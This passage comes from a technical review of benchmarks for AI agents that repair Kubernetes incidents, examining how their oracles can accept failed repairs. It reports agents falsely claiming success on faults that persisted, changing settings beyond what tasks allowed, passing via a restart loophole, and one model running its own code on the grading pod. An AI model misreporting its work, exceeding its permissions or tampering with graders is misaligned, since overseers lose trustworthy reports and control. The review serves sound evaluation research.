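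In production, the first assumption is the most doubtful. Stratus can lock out its own agents, but it can't prevent scheduled releases, sudden increases in traffic or setting changes by engineers. If a disk fails while the agents are only reading data, the severity can rise above b even though Stratus has followed every rule. If the disk fails during a sound repair, Stratus may undo the repair because the severity has risen. Odmark and colleagues' automatic controller has the same weakness.

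### What the severity score misses

Even if all three assumptions hold, the guarantee only limits the measured severity. Chen and colleagues write at one point that the severity decreases steadily, but their rule also keeps changes that leave the severity the same. An agent could therefore make one useless change after another without breaking the rule.

The table gives three made-up examples for the shop whose payment Service forwards requests to the wrong port. Three alerts are active at the start, and each counts as one point.

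| The agent's change | Severity | Decision | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the payment pods more memory | 3 → 3 | Keep | They still cannot pay |
| It shuts down checkout, which clears two alerts about failed and slow payments but sets off one about checkout | 3 → 2 | Keep | They still cannot pay, and now cannot open the checkout page |
| It accidentally stops the program that collects metrics, and all three alerts clear for lack of data | 3 → 0 | Keep | They still cannot pay, and operators no longer see a problem |

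In the second example, one alert replaces two others. The severity score weights them equally, although an alert about a slow recommendation panel matters far less than one about payments. Separate weights for individual alerts would help, but someone would have to choose and maintain them.

The third example is the most dangerous because losing the data looks like a complete recovery. Operators could guard against this by counting missing data as an alert.

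Stratus would keep working on the repair in all of these cases, because its test requests would still fail. In the experiments, it also seems to have undone more changes than the formal rule requires. Chen and colleagues describe each new attempt as starting from the original state, which means that Stratus also undoes changes that left the severity the same but failed the stopping checks. The undo rule limits the damage from a bad attempt, and the stopping checks provide the evidence that an attempt succeeded.

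Chen and colleagues would probably accept most of this criticism. They present the guarantee as a safety property, which in computer science means a promise that something bad never happens. They claim only that it makes liveness, the property that the system eventually becomes healthy, more attainable. They also acknowledge that their method cannot handle several agents making changes at once, that their list of forbidden commands may be incomplete, and that exact undo is hard when an application keeps its own state or interacts with outside systems. For example, if a repair causes the shop to charge a customer twice, restoring a Kubernetes setting won't return the money.

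### How much undo and retry helped

AIOpsLab turns a failure into separate problems of detection, localisation, root-cause analysis and mitigation, and Clark and colleagues point out that it scores each independently. It scores mitigation by the state of the live system after the agent has finished.

Stratus with GPT-4o solved 9 of the 13 mitigation problems (69.2%), while the best competing agent with the same model solved 6. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of Stratus to see which ones mattered. When it could not retry after a failed attempt, it solved only 2 problems (15.4%). When it could retry but had to continue from the state the last attempt had left behind, it solved 3 (23.1%).

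This is fairly good evidence that checking a repair is useful, because an agent can only benefit from a second attempt if something rejects the first. The first plan worked in two problems, so seven of the nine successes came after at least one rejection. The difference between three and nine successes suggests that undo matters too. Chen and colleagues attribute this to failed repairs making the system progressively harder to fix.

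The size of the effect is much less certain. Each problem accounts for 7.7 percentage points, and the results are sensitive to details that have little to do with verification, such as the model's temperature. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which makes the model's output as predictable as possible. At the four higher temperatures they tried, the success rate was between 33.3% and 56.4%, up to 36 points lower than at 0. Undo appears to add 46 points, more than the largest of these drops, so it probably did help on these problems.

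Retries also make a weak check more likely to accept a failed repair. Stratus allows up to ten attempts, including nine retries. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of failed repairs, and its errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of accepting at least one of ten failed attempts. An agent that retries until it passes will therefore tend to find flaws in the check, even if it isn't looking for them.

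That doesn't seem to have happened much on AIOpsLab. Eight of the nine successful runs took less than 14 minutes, while the four failures took 22 to 35. The most likely explanation is that the checks kept rejecting those four repairs until Stratus ran out of attempts. Chen and colleagues also inspected the successful runs and concluded that Stratus had corrected the cause of the failure or the condition that triggered it, but they did not measure how often the checks were wrong.

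### How ITBench scores a repair

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes 42 scenarios for operations agents, made from 21 failures that each appear once with request traces and once without. The failures include memory leaks, wrong program versions and interrupted network connections. Each scenario begins with one or more alerts, and a repair counts as correct if the alerts have cleared.

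This rule is automatic, works for any fault that sets off an alert, and doesn't require a particular repair. It also resembles production, where engineers see an alert and want to clear it. But a cleared alert only shows that a measurement no longer meets the alert's condition, which can happen in many ways.

Jha and colleagues describe a real incident in which engineers received alerts because more than 1% of requests to several services had failed in the last ten minutes. Suppose that a service with steady traffic has been failing 5% of its requests for some time, and an agent then repairs it perfectly. The failures from before the repair still count until they are more than ten minutes old. After t minutes, the measured error rate is

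5% × (10 − t) / 10

The measured error rate takes eight minutes to fall to 1%. If every request had been failing, it would take 9 minutes and 54 seconds. An alert that is still active five minutes after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair failed. An agent that treats it as proof may undo a good repair.

The same delay can hide new damage. Suppose the repair causes another service to start failing 5% of its requests. After t minutes, the error rate over the last ten minutes is 5% × t / 10, which doesn't exceed 1% until two minutes have passed. If Stratus measures the severity during those two minutes, the new alert won't have gone off yet and won't count against the repair. Stratus's test requests might catch the damage sooner, but only if they use the affected service.

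Waiting for the alert to clear solves only part of the problem, because an alert can clear while the fault remains. A service that fails 0.9% of its requests doesn't trigger this alert, even if requests from the same few customers fail every time. An intermittent fault may not occur while the check is running. Customers may also have given up and left, so there are too few requests to reveal the fault.

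Jha and colleagues recognise that an alert can clear temporarily, and they gave their agent a tool called Wait, which lets it pause and check again later. But the agent decides whether to use it, and the paper does not describe a fixed observation window as part of the scoring. An agent that stops while an alert is temporarily clear could therefore receive the same score as one that waited to make sure.

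### Nine successes, eight of them restarts

Chen and colleagues also tested Stratus on 18 mitigation problems from ITBench. With GPT-4o, it solved 9, or 50%, compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent. But when they examined the runs, they found that in eight problems, restarting the affected pods removed the injected fault.

The weakness was in how the benchmark injected those faults. The fault-injection tool targeted a particular pod. When Stratus restarted that pod, Kubernetes created a replacement that did not match the tool's target, so the fault and the alert disappeared. Stratus tended to restart failing pods one after another, and this was enough to solve the problem.

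Restarting a program can be a legitimate mitigation, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work in practice for persistent faults, such as wrong settings and defective hardware. In these eight problems, the restart worked because it broke the connection between the fault and the tool that caused it.

All three of Stratus's stopping checks could pass after such a restart. The alert had cleared, the new pods were healthy, and user requests should have succeeded with the fault gone. The checks would be correct, because the test system had recovered. But the result doesn't show whether the same action would have repaired the failure that the scenario was meant to imitate.

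Discounting all eight problems leaves one success out of 18, or 5.6%. Removing them from the total as well leaves one out of 10, or 10%. Both figures probably understate Stratus's ability. A restart ended each of the eight runs before Stratus had to find a better repair, so those runs don't show that it would have failed if the faults had persisted. Assuming that the ninth success was genuine and that persistence would not have made any other problem easier, Stratus could have solved between 5.6% and 50% of the 18 problems with persistent faults.

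Comparing the 5.6% with the 9.2% for ITBench's own agent would also be unfair, because that agent may have benefited from restarts too. Chen and colleagues did not report how many of its successes depended on them.

An agent can also restart pods without intending to. When it changes the program version or certain other settings in a Deployment, Kubernetes replaces the pods, which has the same effect as restarting them. An irrelevant change could therefore end the fault. Chen and colleagues report that, in the eight problems, about 15% of Stratus's mitigation actions deleted pods that Kubernetes would recreate automatically. Another 44% of its commands that changed the system were mistakes, such as switching to a program version that did not exist, which it noticed and corrected on its next attempt. Most of the others restarted or redeployed pods directly.

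The loophole also affects what ITBench can show about undo. Without retries, Stratus solved 2 of the 18 problems (11.1%). With retries, it solved 9 whether or not it could undo its changes. Chen and colleagues explain that Stratus rarely needed undo because restarts were enough and ITBench mainly checks that there are no immediate alerts. So the evidence that undo improves repairs comes entirely from the 13 problems in AIOpsLab.

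They add that undo could still help with side effects that don't immediately trigger an alert, since without their guarantee nothing ensures that anyone finds and reverses them. But the guarantee doesn't ensure this either. If a side effect causes no alert, no violation of a service-level agreement and no unhealthy node, the severity stays the same and the rule keeps the change. Undo removes such a side effect only if the attempt fails for another reason and Stratus returns to the original state.

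Before testing any agent, the benchmark's designers could expose the loophole by running a script that only restarts every pod. By Chen and colleagues' account, this script should solve about 8 of the 18 problems, or 44%, almost five times the score of ITBench's own agent. The designers could then change those problems so that the fault returns after a restart, or report them separately. Restart tests can also be part of the evaluation itself, as in Fu and colleagues' Incident-Arena.

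### The GPT-4o scores as history

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Jha and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues used the August 2024 version. Stratus has since reached 78.5% on SREGym with a newer model, but SREGym has different problems and a stricter oracle, so the increase from 50% doesn't measure how much the agent improved.

In Jha and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4o repaired 11.4% of the 42 scenarios and correctly diagnosed 13.8%. The abstract of their preprint gives the diagnosis rate, 13.8%, as the share of scenarios that agents "resolve", while the conference version of *ITBench* gives 11.4%.

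The results also varied from run to run. Jha and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with each model, and GPT-4o repaired one scenario in five runs and another in only two. It repaired 2.9% of the scenarios without request traces, which implies a rate of 20% when traces were available.

Newer results under the ITBench name don't necessarily measure repair. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, agents must identify which components contributed to a failure from saved records of the incident. They have no live system to change, so even a perfect score would not show that they could repair one.

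## Incident-Arena: does the repair hold under traffic and after a restart?

Stratus tested each repair with about ten seconds of requests, and ITBench counted a repair as correct once the alerts had cleared. A repair can pass both tests and still fail a few minutes later. In the stricter Incident-Arena benchmark, which Fu and colleagues published in autumn 2026, simulated users keep sending requests for three minutes after the agent has stopped. The oracle also restarts the repaired service or repeats the failure's trigger.

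The benchmark has 20 tasks, each with one or more faults injected into an application on Kubernetes. Thirteen tasks use a Slack-like chat application that the team built, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses the online-shop software Saleor. The agent can read metrics and logs, has limited permission to make changes, and gets one hour. Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of agent and model at every available reasoning level, three times each, for 150 trials per task and 3,000 in total. Averaged over reasoning levels, pass rates ranged from 26% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

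One of the chat tasks combines two faults. The messaging component has too few database connections, which slows messages, and a badly timed database maintenance job stalls sending every minute. An agent that only adds connections will see messages speed up. If it then tests the application for 20 seconds between two stalls, it will find nothing wrong.

### An outcome gate and a safety gate

The oracle has two parts, and a repair must pass both. The outcome gate is an outcome check with a 180-second observation window. It measures latency, the error rate and goodput (roughly, the share of traffic that gets a useful answer) and compares them with limits taken from the healthy system before any trial. Fu and colleagues terminate the agent's process before measuring, so the agent can't keep the system going by hand. The window opens at the start of a full cycle of simulated load, so an agent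 gains nothing by finishing at a quiet moment.

The safety gate tests whether the repair lasts and whether it did any harm. It restarts the affected service or fires the trigger again, then confirms that the corrected setting is still in place. It also confirms that the agent changed only what the task allows and that protected data is intact. Without this gate, an agent could clear a backlog of messages by deleting the queue, and latency and errors would look excellent even though the users' messages were lost.

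If the evidence for any check is missing or malformed, the trial fails. The `skip_if_unevaluable` setting in Odmark and colleagues' framework does the opposite and counts an unreadable condition as passed. Failing the trial may reject a good repair when the monitoring breaks, but that is safer than accepting a failed one.

### Testing the oracle with a known fix and with no action

An oracle is a program and can be wrong, so Fu and colleagues tested theirs in two ways on every task. It had to return a pass after a script applied a reference fix, and a fail after an agent did nothing. It did both on all 20 tasks.

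Each test catches an error that the other misses. The idle agent exposes an oracle that accepts everything, and the reference fix exposes one that rejects everything. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide from the lead author's organisation, explains what can cause each error. If the idle agent passes, the tests are probably not running properly or don't depend on the repair. If the reference fix fails, either the environment is broken or the fix is wrong, and agents may be failing a task that nobody can pass.

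Without these tests, a benchmark can pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in τ-bench. Some of its airline tasks contain deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the records unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Leaving the records unchanged was correct, but it was not evidence that the agent understood the ticket rules.

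The opposite error occurred in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes since its release had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks they examined, lowering one agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. Rerunning a known solution would probably have exposed the problem. Fu and colleagues repeat both of their tests in every experiment to detect whether a task's checks have drifted.

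Still, one run of each kind per task is a small sample. If the oracle wrongly rejected a sound fix 10% of the time, there would still be about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that all 20 reference runs would pass. The runs therefore rule out an oracle that is always wrong on some task, but not one that is sometimes wrong.

The two runs also cover only two of the many things an agent might do. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* (2026) describes an audit of tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, in which reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task accepted an agent that wrote in the expected value without computing it. Another rejected correct solutions because they lacked strings that were not mentioned in the instructions. The two runs would miss both flaws, because a no-action run would fail on both tasks and a reference solution whose author knew the strings would pass.

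Incident-Arena may have a milder version of the second flaw. In 448 failed trials, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. Fu and colleagues could identify the setting in 439 of these trials. In 261, it belonged to a different subsystem from the fault, which seems like a real mistake. In another 70, the agent changed a neighbouring setting in the right subsystem. Since the checks are hidden from the agent, an engineer might have accepted some of these changes as repairs.

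An agent could also attack the oracle. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grading pod. Testing a task with a reference fix and an idle agent would not reveal such a vulnerability, so Fu and colleagues also had other agents try to cheat on each task before accepting it.

Part of this method also works in production, where operators have no reference fix but can still run a check before and after the repair. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes a system for running agents. By default, the system's instructions require an agent repairing code to reproduce the failure first, with the same type of error at the same place in the program, and then to show that the same test passes after the change. The system does not enforce this requirement. For the payment Service with the wrong port, a test payment should fail before anyone corrects the port. If it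 succeeds, it is testing something else, and a success afterwards is not evidence that the repair worked.

### Complete repairs that still failed

Fu and colleagues had a usable record of the agent's actions for 2,967 trials. In 1,638 of them (55%), the agent carried out every action in the reference fix. Judged by a check on settings, these repairs were complete, but only 966 of them (59%) passed. Of the 672 that failed, 340 failed only the outcome gate, 329 failed a safety check, and three are unaccounted for.

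In the 340 outcome failures, the system had not recovered when the agent reported that it had finished. Sometimes the system only needed more time, because a queue was still draining or a program was still restarting. More often, the fault had left damage behind, such as duplicate or inconsistent records, and the measurements stayed outside their limits until someone cleaned it up. Most of these systems did not recover within the three minutes.

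The port example doesn't show this weakness of targeted checks. Payments work again as soon as the wrong port is corrected, but correcting a component that has been writing bad records for twenty minutes only prevents new ones. In the "split sequencer" task, about 30 trials included every reference action, but the per-task results list only two passes. The scripted fix may have passed the same task because it acted before much damage had built up, or because it included cleanup that the list of actions leaves out.

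In many of the 329 safety failures, the agent spoiled its own repair. In 145 trials, the agent moved the maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38 trials, the agent corrected the number of database connections but then raised it above the permitted maximum. An agent that checked its work only once, right after the correct change, would have missed the later mistake.

Only 73 of the 1,329 trials (5.5%) that lacked the full set of reference actions passed. The oracle therefore accepts some repairs that its designers did not list, unlike the replay in R2Act, where a repair off the list could not count as a success.

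When a task has several faults, an agent can easily mistake one improvement for recovery. In 595 trials on the twelve tasks of this kind, the agent carried out only part of the reference fix. It reported that the repair was complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

The paper's totals for passing trials differ slightly. Its classification of failures covers 1,948 trials, which leaves 1,052 passes (35%), but the per-task table of gate verdicts adds up to 1,139 (38%). The counts of complete and incomplete repairs fit the lower figure, because they include 1,039 passes and the 33 trials without a usable record could add at most 33 more. Pass rates for single tasks and models are therefore approximate. The gate table also counts 990 trials that passed one gate and failed the other, and 246 with the reverse result, but its column headings don't identify which gate comes first,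 so we can't tell which gate rejected more repairs.

### Repairs that a restart undid

In 782 trials, or 40% of all failures, the repair held when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Many of these trials also failed for other reasons. When Fu and colleagues assign each failure to a single class, repairs that did not last make up 18 to 33% of failures, depending on the model.

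A restart can undo a repair because a setting often exists in two places. Many databases let an operator change a limit in the running program with immediate effect, but the program reads its settings from a file at startup. If nobody has edited the file, the old limit returns at the next restart, which may come weeks later when Kubernetes moves the pod to another machine. Until then, reading the setting back shows the new limit and customers get good service.

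Such a repair satisfies the first four claims in the table about the port repair and fails the fifth. Monitoring would reveal the failure only if a restart occurred during the observation window. If a program restarted at random times, about once a week on average, an operator would have to watch for about three weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing a restart. Restarting the program deliberately takes a few minutes.

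A restart test can also mislead. In eight ITBench problems, restarting the affected pods was enough to remove the injected fault. An oracle that restarts the service before measuring anything may therefore remove the fault itself and wrongly pass the agent. A run in which the agent does nothing would expose this, because the oracle would perform the same restart and the agent would still pass.

### Why longer waits went with lower pass rates

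Among trials with a complete repair, agents that took longer to report success passed less often. This is unexpected, because so many agents stopped before the system had recovered that waiting longer ought to help. The figures come from the paper's table of behaviour after a complete repair, which covers slightly fewer trials than the counts above.

| Behaviour after the complete repair | Trials | Passed |
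|---|---|---|
| Finished within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Finished after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Finished after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made a further change | 931 | 53.0% |
| Made fewer than 5 read-only checks | 518 | 63.4% |
| Made 5 to 8 read-only checks | 444 | 65.6% |
| Made 9 or more read-only checks | 607 | 52.3% |

The pattern also holds within tasks, which matters because hard tasks might both take longer and fail more often. In 11 of the 12 tasks with enough trials to compare, agents that finished within two minutes passed more often than agents that waited at least five. The average difference across all 12 tasks was 20 points.

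This is only a correlation, because the agents chose how long to wait. An agent has no reason to continue once it sees the service recover, but it keeps looking if it sees errors. The trouble may therefore have caused the delay rather than resulted from it.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 60% of complete repairs leave the system healthy and that waiting makes no difference. If the system is healthy, 40% of agents finish within two minutes, but if trouble remains, only 20% do. Then 24% of all trials are quick and pass, while 8% are quick and fail, so the quick group has a pass rate of 75%. Another 36% are slow and pass, while 32% are slow and fail, so the slow group has a pass rate of 53%. The real figures are close to these, at 72% for the quick agents and about 54% for all the others.

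Delay could also do some harm, since an agent that keeps working has more chances to break something, as happened in the 38 trials with too many connections. Comparing agents on the same task does not separate these explanations. A better experiment would randomly assign agents that have just completed the reference fix either to stop or to wait five minutes without touching anything.

Fu and colleagues conclude that more time and more searching cannot make these trials succeed, but that testing under load and leaving the fix alone can. The advice to test under load follows from their results. Leaving the fix alone would have prevented some of the safety failures, but it wouldn't have helped where the fault had left bad records behind. Those agents still needed to clean up the records, without changing the setting they had already corrected. Where a queue was still draining, a few more minutes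 would probably have been enough.

The evidence about reasoning effort is better, because Fu and colleagues set the effort level themselves. Across the eight models with five reasoning levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per trial more than doubled. The uncertainty interval for the gain runs from −4.8 to +13.8 points, so the extra reasoning may not have helped at all, and it does not replace measuring the service.

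### A fault that came back every second

Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could pass just by reporting success. They changed one of the ERPNext tasks so that a process outside the agent's reach re-applied the database fault about once a second. No repair could last, so the only correct report was that the fault remained. They also set the check on the agent's diagnosis to accept the word "resolved", so only the outcome checks could reject a false report.

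One combination of agent and model attempted the normal and changed tasks 17 times each. On the normal task, it repaired the fault and correctly reported success every time. On the changed task, it reported failure in 6 runs and falsely reported success in the other 11, and the outcome checks rejected all 11 false reports.

The agent's records show that in each of the 11 runs with a false report, it had tested the database with a write, which succeeded because it happened in the short gap before the fault returned. The check was sensible and its result was true, but the agent wrongly concluded from it that the repair had worked.

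Such a write is quite likely to succeed. Suppose the fault returns once a second and the repair takes effect at a random moment in that second. A test write d seconds later succeeds if the fault has not yet returned, which has a probability of 1 − d. That probability is 80% after 0.2 seconds and zero after a full second. An agent that sends its repair and test in the same command will therefore usually see the write succeed, while an agent that waits two seconds will see it fail.

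On the normal task, all 17 of the agent's reports were right, but the faults there stayed away once repaired. This accuracy did not carry over to a fault that returned.

This was an easy test of the oracle because the fault was present for almost the whole 180 seconds. The oracle correctly rejected all eleven reports, but with so small a sample, it could still accept up to 24% of such reports (at the 95% confidence level). The result also does not show whether the oracle would detect a fault that returns every ten minutes.

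### How long to watch after a repair

How long an observation window needs to be depends on how often the failure returns. The simplest assumption is that relapses arrive at random, at a constant average rate r. To find the chance that a window of length T contains none, divide the window into n short slices. Each slice contains a relapse with a probability of about rT/n, so the probability that all n slices are quiet is

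(1 − rT/n)^n

As the slices get shorter and n grows, this approaches

exp(−rT)

This is the probability that the window misses a fault that is still there. With one relapse every ten minutes on average, r is 0.1 per minute. A window of 180 seconds then misses the fault with a probability of exp(−0.3), or 74%. To bring the miss rate down to a chosen level m, the window must last

T = ln(1/m) / r

For m = 5%, ln(1/m) is about 3, so the window has to be about three times the average interval between relapses. If relapses occur every ten minutes on average, the window has to be about 30 minutes.

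| Observation window | Missed: one relapse per 10 minutes | Missed: one per hour | Missed: one per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 74% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 85% | 99.3% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 61% | 98% |
| 3 hours | almost 0% | 5% | 88% |

Incident-Arena's three-minute window reaches a 5% miss rate only for relapses that occur about once a minute. This limit matters less here because the designers know which faults they injected and can set off the triggers themselves. An operator who used the same window for an unknown fault in production would not know what to trigger.

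The same calculation is standard in factories. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives how long a machine must be tested to show that it meets a required average time between failures. With no failures allowed and 95% confidence, the test must last 3.00 times that average. Allowing one failure raises the factor to 4.74, which would lengthen a 30-minute test to 47 minutes.

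NIST explains that a longer test that tolerates a failure is less likely to reject good equipment, because one chance failure no longer decides the result. Suppose a healthy service has a brief, unrelated disturbance once every ten hours on average. A 30-minute window that allows no disturbance rejects about 5% of good repairs, while a 47-minute window that allows one rejects about 0.3%. Allowing a disturbance only makes sense if the check cannot distinguish it from a return of the original failure. If the original failure visibly returns, one occurrence is enough to reject the repair.

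The probability that an accepted repair is bad differs from the 5% miss rate because it also depends on how many repairs fail. If 40% of repairs leave a fault that returns every ten minutes on average, and the rest are sound, 33% of the repairs that survive a three-minute window are bad. With a 30-minute window, the figure is 3%.

Operators can sometimes shorten the wait by watching several copies of a program. For a constant failure rate, NIST treats ten machines running for 100 hours as equivalent to one machine running for 1,000. Similarly, watching ten pods for three minutes is equivalent to watching one pod for 30. But this only works if the pods relapse independently. If a shared database causes the relapses, all ten pods fail together and count as one.

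The assumption of a constant failure rate is often wrong. A program that leaks memory may run perfectly for an hour after each restart and then always fail. A 30-minute window, or any other shorter than an hour, would miss every such relapse. The rate is also usually unknown. The failure rate before the repair is a reasonable first guess, but a partial repair may make failures rarer, and the same window is then more likely to miss one.

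### Relapses on a schedule

Some faults return at regular intervals, which makes them easier to catch. If a relapse occurs exactly once every P minutes and a window of T minutes starts at a random moment, the chance of missing it is 1 − T/P, which falls to zero once the window is as long as the interval. For a ten-minute interval, a 180-second window misses 70% of relapses, about the same as for random relapses at the same average rate. A ten-minute window catches every regular relapse but would still miss random ones 37% of the time.

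This only works if the check is running when the relapse happens. Suppose the maintenance job stalls the chat application for five seconds, always at 30 seconds past the minute. A check that sends one request at the start of every minute will never detect the stall, however long it runs. Continuous traffic, as in Incident-Arena, avoids this problem, and so do test requests at irregular times.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a faulty configuration file caused a large production failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. A database query produced a new version of the file every five minutes. The file was bad only if the query happened to run on a part of the database cluster that had received a recent change. Engineers were applying that change gradually, so good and bad files alternated, and the whole network recovered and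 failed again. At first, the team suspected an attack because of this pattern.

The chance of missing this fault depended on how far the change had spread. If half of the cluster had the change and each query ran on a random part, the chance of five good files in a row would be about 3%, so watching for 25 minutes would nearly always have revealed the fault. If only a tenth had it, the same confidence would have required 33 files, or two and three-quarter hours. Eventually every part of the cluster produced bad files, and the failures became permanent.

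Cloudflare's engineers stopped the production of new files, inserted an old one that they knew to be good, and restarted the software that used it. A targeted check could then confirm that no new file was on its way. Because the engineers knew the mechanism, they did not need a long observation window for this fault.

### Relapses under load

Other relapses depend much more on traffic than on elapsed time. A shop that fails at 1,000 orders a minute may run all night at 100 without errors. Six quiet hours overnight are therefore weak evidence that the repair will hold at the next day's peak. The formula for random relapses can make us too confident in the repair here, because its rate r is close to zero at night and high at noon.

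Cloudflare had a relapse of this kind on the same day. It sent out the correct file at 14:30, and most traffic flowed normally again. The dashboard, where customers manage their settings, had been working since 13:10. But users who had been unable to log in all tried at once, and their repeated attempts slowed the dashboard until it became partly unavailable from 14:40 to 15:30. A three-minute window that opened at 14:30 would have closed seven minutes before this relapse. Prince reports that the team restored the dashboard by giving it more capacity.

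The repair was sound, and a targeted check on the configuration file would correctly have passed. The recovery caused the new failure by releasing the backlog. An outcome check has to cover the components that will receive this traffic, and it has to run until the backlog has cleared.

Retries also sustained the metastable failure in SREGym's hotel reservation site. The early published examples of such failures came from Facebook. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from many other organisations to see how common these failures are.

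If a failure depends on load, it's better to apply the load than to wait for it. A team can replay the busiest hour's traffic against the repaired component, or briefly repeat the stress that started the failure. Incident-Arena can do this freely because its users are simulated. In production, a deliberate restart or a burst of traffic may hurt real customers, so a team would normally run the test on a single copy of the component that receives a small share of requests. Testing one copy may not reproduce a failure that involves the whole system, such as a retry storm between components.

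Triggering a failure on purpose also requires knowing the trigger. If the diagnosis is wrong, the test will pass because it applies the wrong kind of stress. If nobody knows the trigger, a team can only keep watching, and *Linglong Agent Service* warns that the absence of further errors does not prove a repair, because the system may not have met the same conditions again or a rule may have suppressed the error reports. The team can still close the incident after 30 minutes if it keeps the check as an alert until the service has been through a busy day and at least one restart.

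## SRE-Marathon: was it the repair, or would the system have recovered anyway?

A recovery can last through a long observation window even if the repair didn't cause it. Suppose an agent restarts the shop's payment component, and two minutes later payments work again. The restart may have helped. But the evening rush may also have ended, Kubernetes may have replaced a broken pod, or an engineer may have rolled back a bad release at the same moment. In each case, a targeted check passes and an anomaly detector finds nothing unusual. Both examine only the system's current state, so they can't show what would have happened without the restart.

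Customers don't care whether the system recovered because of the repair, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next failure. An agent credited with recoveries it didn't cause will look reliable until a fault occurs that doesn't go away by itself.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an action can change the outcome. A rescue turns a failure into a success, and a harm turns a success into a failure. The average effect is the share of rescues minus the share of harms. Suppose 60 of 100 failing services recover after an agent acts, and 20 of the 100 would have recovered without it. The agent's net contribution is 40 recoveries, but it could have rescued 40 services and harmed none, or rescued 45 and harmed 5 that would otherwise have recovered.

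Xiao and colleagues counted both by running a language-model agent through simulated household tasks, pausing it, and continuing twice from exactly the same state, once with a recovery step and once without. Nobody can copy a live shop this way in the middle of a failure. The nearest equivalent on a test system is a no-action run, which replays the same faults with no repair attempted.

### Recoveries that need no repair

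Kubernetes is built to recover from many failures by itself, which can hide a fault completely. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tainting a machine, which means marking it so that Kubernetes places no new pods there unless they tolerate the mark. The taint is meant to leave a new pod with nowhere to run, but if another machine is available, Kubernetes places the pod there and the service never fails. An agent could then remove the mark, find every pod healthy and report a successful repair.

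Wang and colleagues therefore confirmed each failure on a live cluster before including it in their diagnosis benchmark. They rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because these did not produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. Kubernetes may have masked some, and others may have been too weak to notice.

Self-recovery also happens in production. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, lists "self-recover" as a separate kind of mitigation. Six kinds of deliberate fix account for 80.3% of the incidents, and the remaining 19.7% includes both self-recovery and a catch-all category.

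Alerts don't record whether a repair fixed the service or the service recovered on its own. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) reports that Huawei Cloud's monitoring system marks some alerts "automatically cleared" once the service returns to normal. The mark would be the same after a repair that worked, a repair that had no effect, or no repair at all.

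One simple precaution is to wait before acting. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's cloud handles a machine that stops responding. Unless diagnosis shows an uncorrectable error, the controller gives the machine a set time to recover before rebooting it or moving its virtual machines elsewhere. The wait adds downtime when the machine doesn't recover, but it keeps the quickest self-recoveries out of the repair statistics.

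### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that removes every fault after four to twelve minutes, whatever the agent does. It runs one of three applications, with 11, 20 or 41 services, on Kubernetes under simulated traffic. It injects about 60 faults over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and then no new ones for 30 minutes. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11.

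Some of the faults are flawed code changes that passed the service's tests, so rolling back a release can be a real repair. The agent is not told when a fault begins. It runs every two minutes, receives all the alerts so far, and has 110 seconds to investigate and act.

Because the benchmark removes faults on a schedule, a check made only at the end would find every fault gone, even if the agent had done nothing. Tian and colleagues therefore count a repair only if it meets three conditions. The agent must have acted on a service that the fault can reach through service dependencies. The fault's symptom check must then have returned to healthy and stayed there. The agent must also have acted before the benchmark removed the fault. If the symptom check never failed, the benchmark instead checks that the faulty setting or code is now correct.

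They illustrate the rule with four faults:

| What happened | Counted as a repair? |
|---|---|
| The agent rolled back the faulty service, and the symptom check stayed healthy until the scheduled removal | Yes |
| The agent restarted the service, and the check recovered but failed again before the removal | No |
| The check recovered only when the benchmark removed the fault | No |
| The check never failed, and nothing showed that the faulty setting or code was corrected | No |

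The rule excludes the benchmark's own cleanup, but not every other explanation. If an agent restarts a service for no good reason and Kubernetes clears the symptom a minute later, the agent gets the credit. The affected scope also makes the rule more generous, because an agent can get credit for acting on a service other than the faulty one. When two of the agents, ReAct and Codex, ran on the model Kimi K2.5, every repair credited to them came from such an action. Acting on another service can help if, for example, a neighbouring component is holding broken connections, but coincidence is harder to rule out than when the agent corrects the faulty service itself.

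Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the benchmark with no agent and counting the symptom checks that recover before the scheduled removal. If 4% did, and a useless agent happened to act on the right services beforehand in half of those cases, it would score 2%, close to the best result in the benchmark.

### When one alert fits several faults

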